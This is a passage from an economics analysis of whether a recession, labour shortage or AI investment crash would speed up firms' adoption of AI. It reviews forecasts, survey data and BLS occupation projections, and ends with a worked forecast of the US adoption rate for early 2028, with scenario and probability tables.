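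AI adoption did speed up, so the first and third claims hold on outcome, but it sped up in 2023 or 2024 instead of 2020 or 2021. The Forum's claim scores "partly held" on outcome because the share of EU firms using AI had more than doubled by 2025, but four in five still did not use it. The claim fails on cause only if it is read as being about the pandemic, as many people read it in 2020.

The last claim may well be true, but official surveys cannot test it because they count how many firms use AI, not how heavily they use it. The AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* (2021) found that hiring for AI work kept growing in 2020, which is consistent with committed users spending more while most other firms stayed out. But hiring was already growing before the pandemic, and nobody asked those companies what they would have spent if the pandemic had not happened.

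## Forecasting AI adoption after the next shock

Economists are again forecasting that hard times will speed up automation, this time with AI instead of robots. Since late 2024, economists at the IMF, JPMorgan and elsewhere have argued that the next recession will push firms to replace office workers with AI. Others expect a labour shortage or squeezed profits to have the same effect. None of these forecasts can be scored yet, because the last US recession was in 2020, before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

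### The case for a recession

Gita Gopinath, then the IMF's first deputy managing director, said on stage in November 2024 that in good times firms invest in AI but "hold on to workers". A recession forces them to lay people off, she said, and they then automate the work fully and never refill the jobs. Confino (2024), in *Recession could create an ‘abrupt shift’ in AI adoption*, reported her warning that a lack of job losses today does not rule out "an abrupt shift in a recession".

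Axios' *The next jobs downturn could mean an AI-induced purge* (2025) quoted Murat Tasci, an economist at JPMorgan, who thought that firms might also adopt more AI in a slump because "the cost of adjustment comes down during recessions". Forecasters made the same argument in 2020, but Tasci thought the next recession could displace different workers, those whose tasks are mental and follow no set procedure, such as engineers, designers and lawyers. Such workers hold nearly 45% of American jobs, up from 30% in the early 1980s.

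Tasci's evidence was that by August 2025, for the first time on record, these workers made up a larger share of the unemployed than people from care, food preparation and similar manual jobs. Ma (2025) reports in *This unprecedented shift in unemployment suggests AI could strand white-collar knowledge workers* that he called this "ominous". It is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a group's share of the unemployed rises when the group itself grows, even if each member's risk stays the same, and this group's share of employment has grown by half.

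The historical evidence shows when jobs disappeared, but not when firms bought the machines. American factory employment fell by 26% between 2000 and 2019, mostly during and after two recessions, as Axios noted. NPR's *What if an AI bubble bursts — and that accelerates AI job losses?* (2026) relied on Jaimovich and Siu's finding that routine work declined mainly around recessions. In the German survey, Arntz and colleagues found that investment in the most advanced equipment fell sharply during the pandemic. This counts against Tasci's forecast of faster adoption, but not against Gopinath's, in which firms have already bought the technology and the recession only triggers the layoffs.

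Other officials think the danger is exaggerated. Christopher Waller, a Federal Reserve governor, said in February 2026 that AI is "a tool" and that talk of it replacing people is overstated, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Cook Says Fed May Not Be Able to Counter AI-Driven Job Loss*. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, argued that people still have to give AI context and check its work.

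Firms' own reports support the doubters so far. The Census Bureau has twice asked businesses how AI affected their total employment over the previous six months. In the winter of 2025–26, 2.3% said it had raised employment, 2.0% said it had lowered it and 95.7% reported no change. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, pointed out that the results were almost the same two years earlier. The San Francisco Fed's *AI Adoption and Firms’ Job-Posting Behavior* (2026) found no drop in job advertisements at firms or in industries that use more AI. But all this evidence comes from years without a recession, when Gopinath would expect firms to keep their staff.

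Lisa Cook, another Federal Reserve governor, warned that if AI causes unemployment while output keeps growing, cutting interest rates may raise inflation without bringing the jobs back (Bloomberg, *Cook Says Fed May Not Be Able to Counter AI-Driven Job Loss*, 2026).

### Labour shortages and squeezed profits

The best evidence that worker shortages encourage firms to use AI comes from Germany. Carioli, Czarnitzki and Fernández (2026), in *Evidence on the Adoption of Artificial Intelligence*, studied 2,973 firms and counted the vacancies in 2017 that each firm could not fill, filled late or filled with someone less qualified than it wanted. Of these firms, 37% had at least one such vacancy. Firms with more of them were more likely to start using AI afterwards, and used it for more purposes.

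Ambitious firms may both advertise more jobs and try more technology. To account for this, Carioli and colleagues also predicted each firm's shortage from the number of open vacancies in its district and sector and the number of people there who worked for firms that had gone bankrupt. The result held, but only 86 of the firms had adopted AI, and about half of those used image recognition or machine learning of the kind available in 2018.

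The shortage argument conflicts with Tasci's. When a firm goes bankrupt, its former staff can fill other firms' vacancies, so a recession eases shortages and weakens this motive for adopting AI. The shortage argument therefore predicts faster adoption in a boom. Michael Barr, also a Federal Reserve governor, gave it some support in *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* (2026). He traced five years of faster American productivity growth to the pandemic and the tight labour market that followed, which led firms to invest in labour-saving technology. He thought AI had so far contributed little to this growth.

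NPR described how squeezed profits might speed up AI adoption. Competition between AI companies could push prices down just as other businesses were scrambling to cut costs. But price does not seem to be holding firms back. In the New York Fed's *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026), a survey of firms in New York and northern New Jersey, cost was among the reasons non-users gave least often for not using AI.

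An economic squeeze can also reduce the number of jobs most exposed to AI, even when AI is not the cause. A Brookings review describes research by Iscenko and Millet, who found that job advertisements in these occupations began to fall faster than others in 2022, before ChatGPT's release. They attribute the timing to rising interest rates. If the same jobs decline in the next squeeze, an analyst could easily blame AI by mistake.

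### The official projections

BLS does not forecast shocks. Its projections for 2025–35 assume that the economy will be at full employment in 2035 and that technology will advance at its historical pace. It expects employment to grow by 5.9 million jobs, or 3.5%. It expects office and administrative support to lose 752,100 jobs, the most of any occupational group, and computer and mathematical work to grow by 7.3%. If AI raised productivity equally in every industry, the projected number of jobs would not change, because BLS would still assume full employment.

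In August 2026 BLS added a classification of 831 occupations by their exposure to AI. BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* combines five sources. Three estimate how far AI could assist with an occupation's work, and two measure how people use Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot. BLS converted each score into a rank $r$ between 0 and 1, the share of scores that lie below it, and took two medians for each occupation $o$:

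$$T_o = \text{median}(r_1, r_2, r_3), \qquad U_o = \text{median}(r_4, r_5).$$

$T_o$ is an occupation's theoretical exposure and $U_o$ is its observed use. For example, an occupation with ranks of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 on the first three sources and 0.7 and 0.5 on the other two has $T_o = 0.8$ and $U_o = 0.6$. A clustering algorithm then used both numbers to sort occupations into low, moderate, high and very high exposure.

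BLS warns that the AI exposure categories do not predict jobs, wages or adoption. The very high exposure group has 206 occupations, according to TechInformed. It includes customer service representatives, whose numbers BLS expects to fall by 5%, and web developers, whose numbers it expects to rise by nearly 4%. The theoretical scores are based on AI no better than what existed in mid-2023. The list will still be useful in the next recession because it already exists, so nobody can choose the "exposed" jobs after seeing which ones disappeared.

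Customer service shows how quickly a projection can become outdated. The number of representatives fell by 130,180, or 4.8%, in the year to May 2025, according to the Daily Herald's *US is starting to see heavy job losses*. That is almost as many as the 141,800 jobs BLS projects the occupation will lose over the decade to 2035. The two figures come from different BLS programmes, and one year's change can be noisy.

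That loss happened without a recession, so it does not fit the idea that firms wait for one. AI may not have caused it either, since customer service was already on the World Economic Forum's list of shrinking roles in 2020. BLS had named 18 occupations as likely to be affected by AI. Among them, broadcast announcers and disc jockeys have had one of the steepest declines since May 2022, at 20.8%, but that decline has other plausible causes. The 18 occupations together lost 0.2% of their jobs in the year to May 2025, while total employment grew by 0.8%.

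### A shock that starts in AI investment

The next recession could also begin in the AI industry. In early November 2026, the S&P 500 share index fell 4.4% in one sell-off after American voters backed limits on data centres (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*). Two weeks later, the technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell 10% in a week, and its companies lost more than $4 trillion in value (Croucher, 2026, *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*). Nam (2026, *The AI boom had a really bad week*) described concern about the financial system and the wider economy.

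One concern is that the biggest technology firms' investment relies partly on debt and could stop abruptly if lenders lost faith. The European Central Bank found that most of the giant American cloud companies now spend more cash than they take in, and it cited forecasts that the biggest technology firms' investment could total about $5.5 trillion by 2030.

The direct damage to American output might be small, because much of the equipment comes from abroad. Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026) calculates that falling imports would offset much of the lost investment. Households would also feel poorer. By an estimate that Econbrowser cites, Americans spend about 2.7 cents more for each extra dollar of shares they own. A loss of $4 trillion, if households bore all of it, would therefore cut spending by

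$$0.027 \times \$4 \text{ trillion} \approx \$108 \text{ billion},$$

or about half a percent of consumer spending, which had grown by 2.5% over the year to the third quarter. The consultancy Capital Economics also expected slower growth without a recession, provided demand for AI services held up, according to EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026). Neither calculation allows for a financial panic, which Econbrowser regards as the main uncertainty.

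A crash would affect the firms that use AI differently from the companies that make it. Users would still have the models already trained, and price wars could make those models cheaper. But AI companies short of cash might raise prices, withdraw free versions or go out of business. The pandemic is no guide here, because it raised demand for video-calling software without harming the companies that sold it.

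### A worked forecast

Suppose a US recession begins in mid-February 2027. What share of American firms will use AI a year later?

The forecast is for the share of all employer businesses that report, in the Census Bureau's biweekly survey, using AI in any business function in the previous two weeks. Each firm answers once every twelve weeks, as Willison explains, so the forecast covers the average of the six surveys from January to March 2028. It applies only if the National Bureau of Economic Research, which dates American recessions, places the start of a recession between January and March 2027. The forecast is void if the Census Bureau changes the scope of its question again, because the change in November 2025 raised the rate by more than any recession is likely to.

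AI adoption averaged 24.1% across the six surveys to 1 November 2026, according to figures Kent Applied tabulated. It averaged 17.9% across the first six surveys after the November 2025 change, 40 weeks earlier. That is a gain of about 8 percentage points a year, but growth has sped up, to nearly 11 points a year since June.

**Stated plans.** In two comparisons from 2026, using data from the U.S. Census Bureau and *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, firms planned an average gain in AI adoption of 3.7 points over six months and achieved 4.0. Raising plans by about a tenth to match gives 8 points a year. The forecast uses 9.5, midway between that and the recent rate of 11.

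**Capital or subscription.** Three-quarters of service firms and more than 90% of manufacturers in the New York Fed survey described their AI spending as minimal to modest, which included using only free tools. For the Census question, then, AI resembles the laptops and office software of 2020 more than it resembles robots. In the German survey, the yearly share of firms making any investment in advanced office technology was 1.07 times its old rate during the pandemic, while the gain in how much of their office equipment was advanced slowed to a third. Since the Census Bureau asks only whether a firm uses AI at all, the first figure deserves more weight, say three-quarters:

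$$m = 0.75 \times 1.07 + 0.25 \times 0.33 \approx 0.9.$$

Here $m$ is the pace of adoption during the recession as a fraction of the old pace. The share of firms using AI a year after the recession starts is then

$$A = 24.1 + \frac{20}{52}\,g + m\,g,$$

where $g$ is the old pace in points a year. The middle term covers the 20 weeks between the latest average and the start of the recession. With $g = 9.5$ and $m = 0.9$, the forecast is 36%. The table changes one assumption at a time.

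| Assumption | $g$ | $m$ | Share using AI, early 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recession, central case | 9.5 | 0.9 | 36% |
| No recession | 9.5 | 1.0 | 37% |
| Slower trend before the recession | 8 | 0.9 | 34% |
| Faster trend before the recession | 11 | 0.9 | 38% |
| AI crash halves the pace | 9.5 | 0.5 | 33% |
| Pace falls to a third, as with advanced equipment in Germany | 9.5 | 0.33 | 31% |
| Pace doubles, as fear of falling behind or cost-cutting takes hold | 9.5 | 2.0 | 47% |

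**Pull-forward.** A recession might lead firms to adopt AI earlier than they had planned. If the pace of adoption rose by half, the share would reach 42% in early 2028. If the extra firms had only moved their plans forward, growth would then slow and the share would return to its old path, at 47%, by early 2029. If the recession had raised the pace permanently, the share would be 56% by then. The forecast therefore needs a second measurement in early 2029 to distinguish these cases.

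The probabilities below are a judgement, wide enough to allow for errors in both $g$ and $m$.

| Share of firms using AI, early 2028 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Below 28% | 5% |
| 28% to 32% | 20% |
| 32% to 40% | 55% |
| 40% to 45% | 15% |
| Above 45% | 5% |

The share has an 80% chance of falling between about 29% and 43%. If a crash in AI investment started the recession, some probability should move from the middle to the lower bands, and the central figure should be nearer 33%.

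A result of 40% would not show that the recession had sped up adoption, because a slightly faster trend would produce the same number without a recession. Judging the cause would again require an estimate of what adoption would have been had there been no recession.

### Whether the pandemic record applies

Much of the pandemic evidence is about robots, kiosks and complex software, which firms had to buy, install and connect to their other systems. An employee can start using a chatbot in minutes. AI can also do much more than the machines of 2020. Older automation followed rules that people had to write down, but AI learns from examples and can attempt work that nobody can fully describe. Barr reports that at the Federal Reserve, AI tools halved the time needed to update hundreds of databases and found and fixed 30% more problems during testing than earlier projects had.

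AI adoption has also exceeded firms' own plans. In August 2025, 40% of service firms in the New York Fed survey used AI and 44% expected to within six months. A year later, 61% used it. Among manufacturers, 26% used AI in August 2025 and 33% expected to within six months, but 51% used it a year later. Doubling the planned gains to cover a full year gives only 48% for service firms and 40% for manufacturers.

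A central forecast of 36% is too low if AI spreads like video calls. But remote work lasted because lockdowns forced firms to pay its setup costs and learn what it was worth, and a recession doesn't force any firm to use AI. If trying AI costs almost nothing, the firms that would benefit can also try it now. The low cost is therefore a good reason to expect fast adoption, but not to expect a recession to speed it up.

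Tasci's argument is stronger for reorganising work around AI, which is the costly part. Most firms have not done this. In the median service firm that uses AI, 17% of workers use it, and in the median manufacturer 7% do. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries for *Firm Data on AI* (2026). The executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the past three years.

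The obstacles are mostly inside firms. About half of the non-users in the New York Fed survey said AI does not suit their kind of work. More than a third worried about privacy and security, a similar share worried about accuracy, and roughly a third lacked staff with the skills to use it. Barr notes that redesigning factories around electricity took decades, and that manufacturers that adopt new technology often become less productive before they improve. A recession gives staff more time for such changes, but it leaves managers with less money and makes them less willing to accept early losses.

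Preparation can also take years to affect AI adoption. *Organizational Technology Ladders* (2026) used American job advertisements to show that firms that hired more remote workers in 2021–22 later sought more generative AI skills. A remote share 10 percentage points higher raised the share of advertisements mentioning these skills by at least 0.4 points by 2024. This is probably because remote work led firms to invest in data systems, cloud access and security, which AI also needs. The pandemic may therefore have helped AI spread, through a small and delayed effect that national adoption figures are too coarse to show. The next shock could do the same, with most of its effect coming after 2028.

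Firms' plans to cut staff need a different correction from their plans to adopt AI, because firms seem to have underestimated how soon they would use AI but overestimated how soon it would replace workers. Fortune (2025) reported that 13% of service firms using AI in August 2025 expected to lay people off because of it within six months. A year later, the New York Fed found that 4% had done so in the previous six months, though the two periods do not match exactly.

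### Which data would settle it

Remote work jumped within weeks of the first lockdown. If a recession affected AI in the same way, the Census rate should rise much faster than before within months. The old pace of 9.5 points a year amounts to about 2 points in twelve weeks. A gain of 4 points or more in the first twelve weeks of a recession would support the comparison with video calls, while a gain of 2 points or less would support the view that obstacles inside firms determine how fast they adopt AI. Single surveys are too noisy for this test. In early 2026, the rate fell from 18.9% to 17.5% within two weeks, during a year of steady growth.

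A rise in the share of firms using AI would be weak evidence of its effect on jobs. The most useful early figures are the share of workers who use AI in each firm and the share of firms that report layoffs because of it. If Gopinath is right, the share of firms reporting such layoffs should rise well above 4% in a recession even if no more firms adopt AI. The decisive evidence would come in the recovery, when employers either refill jobs such as those in customer service or leave them empty. Economists could use BLS's exposure categories to compare those jobs with less exposed ones in the same industries, which would separate the effect of AI from that of weak demand.
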